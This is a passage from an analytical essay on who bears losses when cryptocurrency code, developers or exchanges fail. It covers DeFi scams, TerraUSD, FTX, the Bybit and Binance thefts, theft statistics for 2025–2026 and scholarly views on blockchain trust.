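No published study appears to have asked cryptocurrency users how they divide the blame for a loss between the code, its developers and the company they used to access it. The closest evidence is in *I Experienced More than 10 DeFi Scams* (Liu, Huh and colleagues, 2024). It reports interviews with 14 DeFi users, 11 of them victims of thefts or scams, and a survey of another 493 in the United States, between June and October 2023.

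More than half of the victims said the incident had not changed how they saw DeFi's security. Many moved to another DeFi service to win back their losses and took no new precautions. Many participants already thought DeFi less secure than ordinary finance, but they valued its transparency and independence and hoped to make money. Liu, Huh and colleagues compare this behaviour to a gambling addiction.

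Victims who switch to another service probably blame the particular service or its founders more than the idea of relying on code, though some may switch without thinking about blame because they want to recover their losses quickly. Founders are often at fault, and one of participants' main worries was the "rug-pull", in which the people behind a project disappear with its users' money. Some users also misunderstood what had put them at risk, and many wrongly believed that two-factor authentication, such as a login code sent to a phone, would protect them from a rug-pull or a faulty contract.

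The survey cannot measure how many people give up after a loss, because it recruited only current users. To qualify, they had to name the service they used most and give the address of its smart contract. Anybody who had lost their savings in 2022 and returned to the bank would not have qualified. In the forecasting experiments, by contrast, all participants had to make a choice after seeing the errors, including those who no longer wanted to use the model.

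More participants opposed regulating DeFi than supported it, mainly because they feared extra taxes and the loss of DeFi's independence. So experience of failures had not led most of these users to want official protection, though people who wanted it may have already left.

An experiment could measure blame more directly. Researchers could describe the same $1,000 loss to everyone but randomly vary whether it was caused by a mistake in the code, a dishonest founder or a company that froze withdrawals. Participants would then say who was responsible and whether they would next use another protocol, a company or a bank.

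## What the cases share and where they differ

The six cases show who noticed each failure, who could repair it and who paid for it, but researchers know little about whom users blame for a loss.

| Case | What failed | Who noticed | Who could repair it | Did an institution step in? | Who bore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitcoin's software, 2010, 2013 and 2018 | Checks on payments, and agreement between two versions | Developers, miners and an exchange operator | Developers, once miners and users installed the change | No | Mostly miners, who lost the rewards for abandoned blocks |
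| The DAO, 2016 | The order of steps in one contract | Programmers, days before the theft | Ethereum's developers, miners and users together | No court or government | Few investors, because a hard fork refunded them |
| TerraUSD, 2022 | A rule for holding the price at a dollar | Large holders | Nobody, once Luna had lost its value | Courts, after the collapse | Token holders, especially small ones |
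| FTX, 2022 | A company that spent its customers' coins | A news site and a rival exchange | Nobody without billions of dollars | A bankruptcy court | Customers, who got dollars back but missed the rise in prices |
| Tornado Cash, 2026 | The mathematics behind its proofs, according to two researchers | The same researchers | Nobody, short of a hard fork | Not to protect deposits | Nobody yet, as far as anyone has reported |
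| Cryptography, December 2026 | Some widely used methods, which officials have not named | Researchers at two AI companies | Bitcoin's developers and users, if the problem affects Bitcoin | Governments gave warnings but no compensation | Owners who sold as the price fell |

Specialists or insiders noticed every failure before most users did, and the outcome depended heavily on what they did next. Developers found and repaired Bitcoin's inflation bug in 2018, and no bitcoin owner lost money. When large holders of TerraUSD saw that it was in trouble, they sold, and the smallest holders lost three-quarters of what they had. Courts recovered most of the missing money only in the case of FTX, which was a company with investments to sell.

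### The power to change a program

Bitcoin and Ethereum recovered because people could change the software, whereas Tornado Cash's depositors can only leave. A newer incident shows how much money such intervention can save. On 3 December 2026 an attacker used a bug in ApeChain, a blockchain for a collection of digital art, to double their balance 28 times in one transaction, from 1 ApeCoin to about 268 million. White, in *Hydration exploited for $2.23 million*, reports that the attacker moved about 138 million of them, worth nearly $10 million, to Ethereum. The team running ApeChain froze the other 130 million and paused the whole chain. Bitcoin's users dealt with a large number of false coins in 2010 without anyone able to pause the chain, but a bitcoin was then worth less than ten cents.

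Using the power to pause quickly matters as much as having it. The lending service Venus paused within hours of an attack in September 2025 and recovered the funds, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise*. A security company had noticed suspicious activity 18 hours before the attack. In November 2026 the investment firm K3 Capital paused one of its smart contracts 40 minutes after a theft began, but White notes that attackers had taken almost all of the contract's $3.43 million within minutes.

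Thieves can also use the power to make changes. Days after the K3 theft, someone used a governance account at a service called Pots Money to create a billion new tokens and exchange them for $5.71 million of other people's stablecoins. The captured vote at Tornado Cash in 2023 and the "allow negative" setting at FTX were also abuses of this power.

The trade-off is easy to write down. Let *f* be the chance that somebody finds a fatal fault in a program in a given year, *r* the share of such faults that people repair in time, and *a* the chance that somebody abuses the power to change the program. If each chance is small and either event loses everything, the yearly risks are roughly:

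unchangeable program: *f*

changeable program: (1 − *r*)*f* + *a*

A program that people can change is safer than one they can't if *a* < *rf*, where *a* is the yearly chance that someone abuses the power to change it, *f* is the yearly chance of a fault, and *r* is the share of faults that people catch in time. If *f* is 2% and *r* is 75%, the changeable program is safer only if the chance of abuse is below 1.5% a year.

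Nobody knows these numbers for any real program, but the cases suggest roughly how high or low they are. For Bitcoin, *a* is low because no single person can make others install a change. Obvious faults in Bitcoin have been fixed quickly, but a contested one would probably be fixed slowly. A small service whose founders hold the keys can act in minutes, but so can anyone who deceives those founders. Tornado Cash's developers brought *a* almost to zero for the ether pools, which was a good choice while *f* looked tiny but became a bad one when two researchers said that BN254 was insecure.

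### What thieves exploited in 2025 and 2026

Six famous failures are a poor sample, because people remember them for being unusual. Counts of thefts partly correct for this. The best-known counts come from Immunefi, which runs programmes that pay people for reporting faults, and Chainalysis, which traces stolen coins. Both sell security services, so they have a commercial reason to stress the danger. Immunefi also has a reason to show that finding faults early works.

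Chainalysis counted more than $3.4 billion stolen in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that one theft, from the exchange Bybit, made up about 40% of this total, and the three largest thefts more than two-thirds. Immunefi's total for the first eleven months of 2026 is far higher, at $8.84 billion in 377 incidents. Basis Desk's *Crypto Hacks Nearly Triple in 2026 as AI Accelerates Flaws* (2026), which a machine wrote under an editor's supervision, attributes $7.3 billion of this to stolen keys and other infrastructure failures.

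In *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security*, Beyer (2026), who works for a firm that audits code, classified 218 incidents between January 2022 and March 2026, with losses of $7.76 billion. He found that stolen keys, deceived staff, compromised suppliers and captured votes together accounted for about half of all the money lost and 71% of the money lost in 2025.

These shares depend heavily on one theft a year. The last column removes Bybit from the figures for 2025 and Binance, which lost $6.3 billion in October, from those for 2026:

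| Period | Count | Total stolen | Share lost through people, keys or infrastructure | Same share without the largest theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Beyer | $2.36 billion | 71% | About 25% |
| January to November 2026 | Immunefi | $8.84 billion | 83% | About 39% |

Thieves took most of the money through people and their keys, but that does not mean code is now safe. In a typical month without a record theft, faults in programs and their rules may well cost more. Thefts that exploit these faults are also more common. TRM Labs' *H1 2026 Crypto Hacks Reach Record High* (2026) classes 125 of the 207 thefts in the first half of 2026 as exploits of smart contracts.

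The classification is debatable too. Beyer says somebody stole $624 million from the Ronin network in 2022 by obtaining the keys of five of its nine validators. Yet his total for human causes that year is only $502 million, so he must have counted Ronin elsewhere. Counting it as a human cause would raise the human share for the whole period from about 50% to 58%.

Many of these services had paid outside experts to check their code. *The ack3 H1 2026 DeFi Incident Dataset* (Gattermayer, Kalivoda and Bašović, 2026) covers 135 incidents in the first half of 2026 and lists earlier public audits for 68 of them. In 46 of the 68, the attacker got in through something the auditors had not examined, such as a website, a cloud account or a later version of the program. These 46 accounted for 94% of the money lost from audited projects, or 72% without the two largest thefts. The dataset comes from a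 company that sells wider reviews, so the finding suits its business. It also includes no services that escaped attack, so we cannot tell from it how many thefts the audits prevented. Still, the finding is a reasonable warning to users who assume "audited" means that everything has been checked.

Theft counts leave out many losses, including coins whose owners lost their keys. They also exclude the billions that holders of TerraUSD lost when it collapsed, because the collapse didn't require anyone to steal anything.

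### Valid signatures from deceived people

Bybit kept much of its ether in a wallet that required several people to approve each transaction. In February 2025 North Korean hackers compromised a developer's laptop at an outside company whose platform Bybit used (Gerut 2026, *North Korean operatives stole $2 billion last year*). Bybit's staff then signed what looked like a routine request but was a disguised change to the wallet's contract, which let the hackers take about $1.5 billion. Beyer points out that auditors had checked the contract but not the screen on which people approved transactions.

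Every signature in the Bybit theft was genuine, and Ethereum carried out the instruction correctly. The theft depended on replacing the wallet's code, so a wallet whose code couldn't be replaced would have resisted this attack. The same hackers might still have deceived the staff into approving an ordinary payment. Bybit borrowed to cover the loss and continued to let customers withdraw their funds.

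The Binance theft of 29 October 2026 was four times as large and apparently started in a similar way. Martin (2026), in *Binance hit by record $6.3 billion crypto hack, scrambles to freeze funds*, reports that the company suspected an engineer's laptop, through which the attacker could submit withdrawals, and had found no sign that anyone had copied its private keys. The thieves moved the money across 20 blockchains in about 20 minutes. Binance's latest proof of reserves had shown more than enough coins to repay everyone, but even an accurate proof could not prevent a later theft.

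Binance stopped withdrawals and promised to cover the losses. *Binance lifts crypto withdrawal freeze as '$6.3bn theft recovery complete'* (Cabral, 2026) reports that the company had restored withdrawals by 27 November. Within a day of the theft, Binance said it had frozen about $3 billion. Freezing works only where someone controls the token or the account, as Circle controls USDC, so some of Binance's customers still have their money because of a kind of control that Bitcoin's design rules out.

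Other incidents do not fit neatly into either category. Chainflip, a service for exchanging coins between blockchains, lost $12 million in November 2026 to someone who signed a transaction with its key. This is puzzling, as White explains, because the key was split among 150 operators, at least 100 of them had to take part in a signature, and the service changed the key every three days. A thief who stole the pieces one at a time would have had to break into 100 computers before the next change. A fault in the software that handled the key seems at least as likely, in which case the incident would count as a fault in code rather than a stolen key. Chainflip said it had found and closed the leak but did not publish an explanation. The thief exchanged the tokens for ether, which no company can freeze, and sent it through Tornado Cash.

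Hydration, a lending service with its own blockchain, lost about $2.23 million in early December. The attacker forged a price message that made the service value a small deposit at billions of dollars, then borrowed against it. The lending rules may have worked as intended, but with a false price. Terra's contract also relied on prices from outside the blockchain. This problem is hard to avoid in general because a blockchain can check a signature but not the price of ether.

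People who guard their own keys avoid the risk of a careless exchange, but they still face other human risks. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) lists among the year's largest thefts one of $130 million involving Coldcard wallets, which store keys offline. Some criminals threaten the owner instead. Chainalysis counted $58 million taken by violence in 2025 and more than $30 million in the first half of 2026 (The Block's *More than $30 million stolen in violent crypto attacks in 2026* (2026)). These sums are small beside the exchange thefts, but bank customers have some protection against such threats because they cannot empty a savings account in the middle of the night.

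### Losses compared with the money held

The significance of a theft depends on how much money the system holds. Immunefi puts all thefts in 2025 at 2.8% of DeFi's total value locked. Without the Bybit theft and a group of large thefts from personal wallets, the figure is 0.66%, and Immunefi calls 2025 the strongest year on record for code security.

The 2.8% is hard to interpret because it was calculated by dividing thefts from exchanges and private wallets by money that was in neither. The claim about a record year also compares an adjusted figure for 2025 with an unadjusted 1.5% for 2024. Excluding the 2024 thefts from two exchanges, DMM Bitcoin and WazirX, which totaled about $540 million, lowers the 2024 figure to roughly 0.9%. Security probably improved, then, but by much less than that comparison suggests. The improvement is clearer over a longer period. Immunefi's *The Ecosystem Vulnerability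 Scoreboard* reports that losses at DeFi services fell from $2.62 billion in 2022 to $534 million in 2024, before rising to $680 million in 2025.

Exchanges lost about $1.8 billion in 2025. At the end of that year they held at least 2.5 million bitcoins, worth $200 billion at a cautious $80,000 each. Their losses therefore equaled less than 1% of the value of their bitcoin, and a smaller share of everything they held. That is not obviously worse than DeFi's record. Exchanges dominate the loss totals partly because so many people leave coins with them. But 2026 looks much worse, because the Binance theft alone equals about 4% of the value of the same bitcoin holdings at $60,000 each.

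Bank customers lose far less to thieves. UK Finance, the British banks' trade body, counted about £1.2 billion of payment fraud in 2024, while British households alone had well over £1.5 trillion in bank deposits. The fraud was less than a tenth of one percent of those deposits, even including payments that customers were tricked into making, most of which would not appear in a count of cryptocurrency thefts.

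Banks can also stop a payment while somebody checks it. In February 2016 hackers, whom American investigators later linked to North Korea, sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York orders to pay out $951 million belonging to Bangladesh's central bank. The New York Fed blocked most of the orders, and the thieves got away with $81 million.

The larger difference is whether customers get their money back after a loss. An American who reports an unauthorised electronic payment within two business days usually loses no more than $50. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers tricked into making a domestic transfer, up to £85,000. Deposit insurance covers customers if their bank fails. By contrast, Global Ledger's *2025 Laundering Race Report* (2026) estimates that only about 7% of the cryptocurrency stolen in 2025 was returned.

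That figure leaves out companies that repay customers with their own money, as Binance did. But customers had only Binance's word beforehand that it would repay them, and there may be less money next time. Brooks (2026), in *Binance Repays Users After $6.3B Hack, but SAFU Is Half Full*, reports that Binance's emergency fund held about $500 million in early December, less than a twelfth of what the thieves took.

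### Artificial intelligence on both sides

Immunefi says that AI helped researchers find 37 critical faults in November 2026, and Basis Desk's report attributes a rise in attacks to the same tools. The second claim is plausible but harder to support. TRM Labs counted 207 thefts in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier, while the money stolen fell from $2.3 billion to $972 million. One would expect this pattern if AI had made small thefts easier to attempt, but better detection or a larger number of badly made services could also explain it. The counts do not record which thieves used AI.

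Old contracts are a likely target, because searching them for faults used to cost more than most of them were worth. Gattermayer and colleagues list a theft of $26 million in 2026 from an old Truebit contract that failed to check whether a sum was too large. The same type of mistake created 184 billion bitcoins in 2010. Whether or not the thief used AI, cheaper searches raise *f*, the chance that somebody finds a fatal fault. The owners of a changeable program can run the same search first and repair what they find, but nobody can repair an unchangeable one, so immutability becomes riskier as the tools improve.

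Some people who find faults may exploit them for the money. In the first half of 2026 Immunefi paid about $13.5 million for 837 valid reports, according to The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* (2026). That is an average of about $16,000 each, whereas the median theft in the ack3 dataset was $413,000. Many of the 837 faults were presumably minor, and an honest researcher does not risk prison, so the real gap is smaller than it looks. Hydration, ApeChain and Chainflip each offered the thief a tenth of the money for returning the rest.

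AI seems less helpful against the largest thefts so far. A tool that analyzes smart contracts would not have detected that an attacker controlled a Bybit supplier's laptop.

### Moving trust instead of removing it

Bruce Schneier's 2019 essay *Blockchain and Trust* argues that blockchains shift some trust from people and institutions to technology, and that this is usually a bad exchange. Users have to rely completely on the cryptography, the software and the network, any of which can fail on its own. When one does, "there is no recourse". Schneier thinks people behave well because morals, reputation, institutions and security technology work together, and that blockchain enthusiasts try to rely on security technology alone.

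The events of December 2026 fit Schneier's argument well. He wrote that people judge even cryptography by its reputation, and bitcoin owners that week had little else to judge it by. The DAO fits his argument worst. Schneier says that a bug in a smart contract costs its users all their money, but The DAO's investors got theirs back without the involvement of a court or government. He cites that episode himself as proof that people will always need to override the rules, but if they can do so, users have some recourse. His claim would be stronger if he had said that users cannot know in advance whether they will have any, as the different fates of The DAO's investors and Parity's customers show.

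Aramonte, Huang and Schrimpf, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), argued in the bank's quarterly review in 2021 that DeFi suffers from a "decentralisation illusion" because people have to be able to intervene. They apply a familiar idea from economics to programs: no contract can specify what to do in every possible situation, so somebody must have the authority to decide the rest. DeFi services therefore have some form of governance, usually votes by token holders, and a few large holders tend to dominate it. The economists see an advantage in this, because regulators can treat those holders much as they treat the managers of a company. The argument shouldn't be rejected just because the central banks that own the BIS might be expected to like its conclusion.

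Tornado Cash's ether pools fit the economists' argument least well, since they ran for more than six years with nobody in charge. A simple enough program can evidently do without governance for a long time. But then a situation arose for which the program had no rule, and no one had the authority to respond, which is the difficulty the economists describe. Their argument is best understood as a claim about what long-lived systems need, so this exception does not refute it.

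### What defenders of code answer

Defenders say that anyone can inspect open code, which is more than a bank allows. This is a real advantage. Outsiders discovered the true purpose of Bitcoin's 2018 repair by reading its code, and FTX could hide Alameda's exemption only because its software was private. The argument is weakest for December's cryptographic warnings, because nobody could tell from Bitcoin's public signature code whether the mathematics was sound.

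A second answer is that users can leave, or copy the system and carry on without the people they distrust. Ethereum Classic's founders did so after The DAO. This defence is weakest for TerraUSD, because users leaving destroyed it, and a copy of Luna would have been worthless without buyers. Binance's customers could not leave for several weeks. The right to leave protects people best when their departure doesn't reduce what is left for others.

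Several readers commenting on Schneier's essay pointed out that banks also fail. One argued that cryptocurrency is useful because it fails in different ways from banks, and gave the example of a young Saudi woman who wants to leave the country but needs her father's signature to open a bank account. Someone in her position might sensibly accept a risk of theft that a customer of a well-run bank would not. This argument requires only that banks and code seldom fail together, even if code is no safer. USDC's weekend below a dollar is the hardest case for the argument, because one bank's failure pulled down two stablecoins. Someone holding bitcoin in her own wallet had no such link to the bank, so the argument works better for her than for most stablecoin users.

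### Legitimacy and law

Vitalik Buterin offers a different account of what holds a blockchain together. In a 2021 essay, he describes legitimacy as a self-supporting pattern of acceptance, in which people go along with an outcome because each expects the others to. They may accept it because it seems fair, followed an agreed process, or has worked before, or because they had a say.

His main example is Steem, a blockchain for social media. In 2020 the entrepreneur Justin Sun bought the company behind it, along with a large stock of coins that carried votes. Exchanges helped him take control of the network by voting with their customers' deposits. Sun had won under the rules, but many users did not regard the result as legitimate, so they copied the record to a new blockchain, Hive, and left out his company's coins.

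Legitimacy explains much that the code alone does not. The DAO fork succeeded because exchanges, miners and users each expected the others to follow it, and the attempt to enlarge Bitcoin's blocks failed because its backers could not create that expectation. Legitimacy also helps to explain why Bitcoin's supply limit has survived. It explains FTX least well. FTX's customers never accepted or rejected Alameda's special treatment, because Bankman-Fried hid it from them, and he did not need their agreement to spend their money. Legitimacy limits what people can do openly on a shared network, but it protects much less against someone who acts in secret.

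The legal scholar Kevin Werbach thinks that code and law should support each other. Schneier summarises the four kinds of trust in Werbach's 2018 book, *Blockchain and the New Architecture of Trust*: trust between individuals, in a powerful state, in intermediaries such as credit card companies, and in a distributed system such as a blockchain. Werbach argues that trust in a distributed system is new and valuable but not enough by itself, because programs contain mistakes and people disagree about what they meant. Courts can interpret an agreement and compensate people harmed by a breach, but they are slow and their authority ends at national borders. A smart contract could therefore handle routine payments, while a written agreement sets out who decides disputes and what happens if the program fails.

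The DAO's terms did the opposite by putting the code first. FTX's bankruptcy also supports Werbach, since a court got customers their dollars back when no program could have. Tornado Cash fits his proposal worst. A court can convict its developers or lift the sanctions, but no judge can make the pools return a deposit, and nobody can now add an arbitrator to them. Law and code can be combined only if somebody keeps the power to carry out a court's decision, and a thief can gain that power by deceiving that person.
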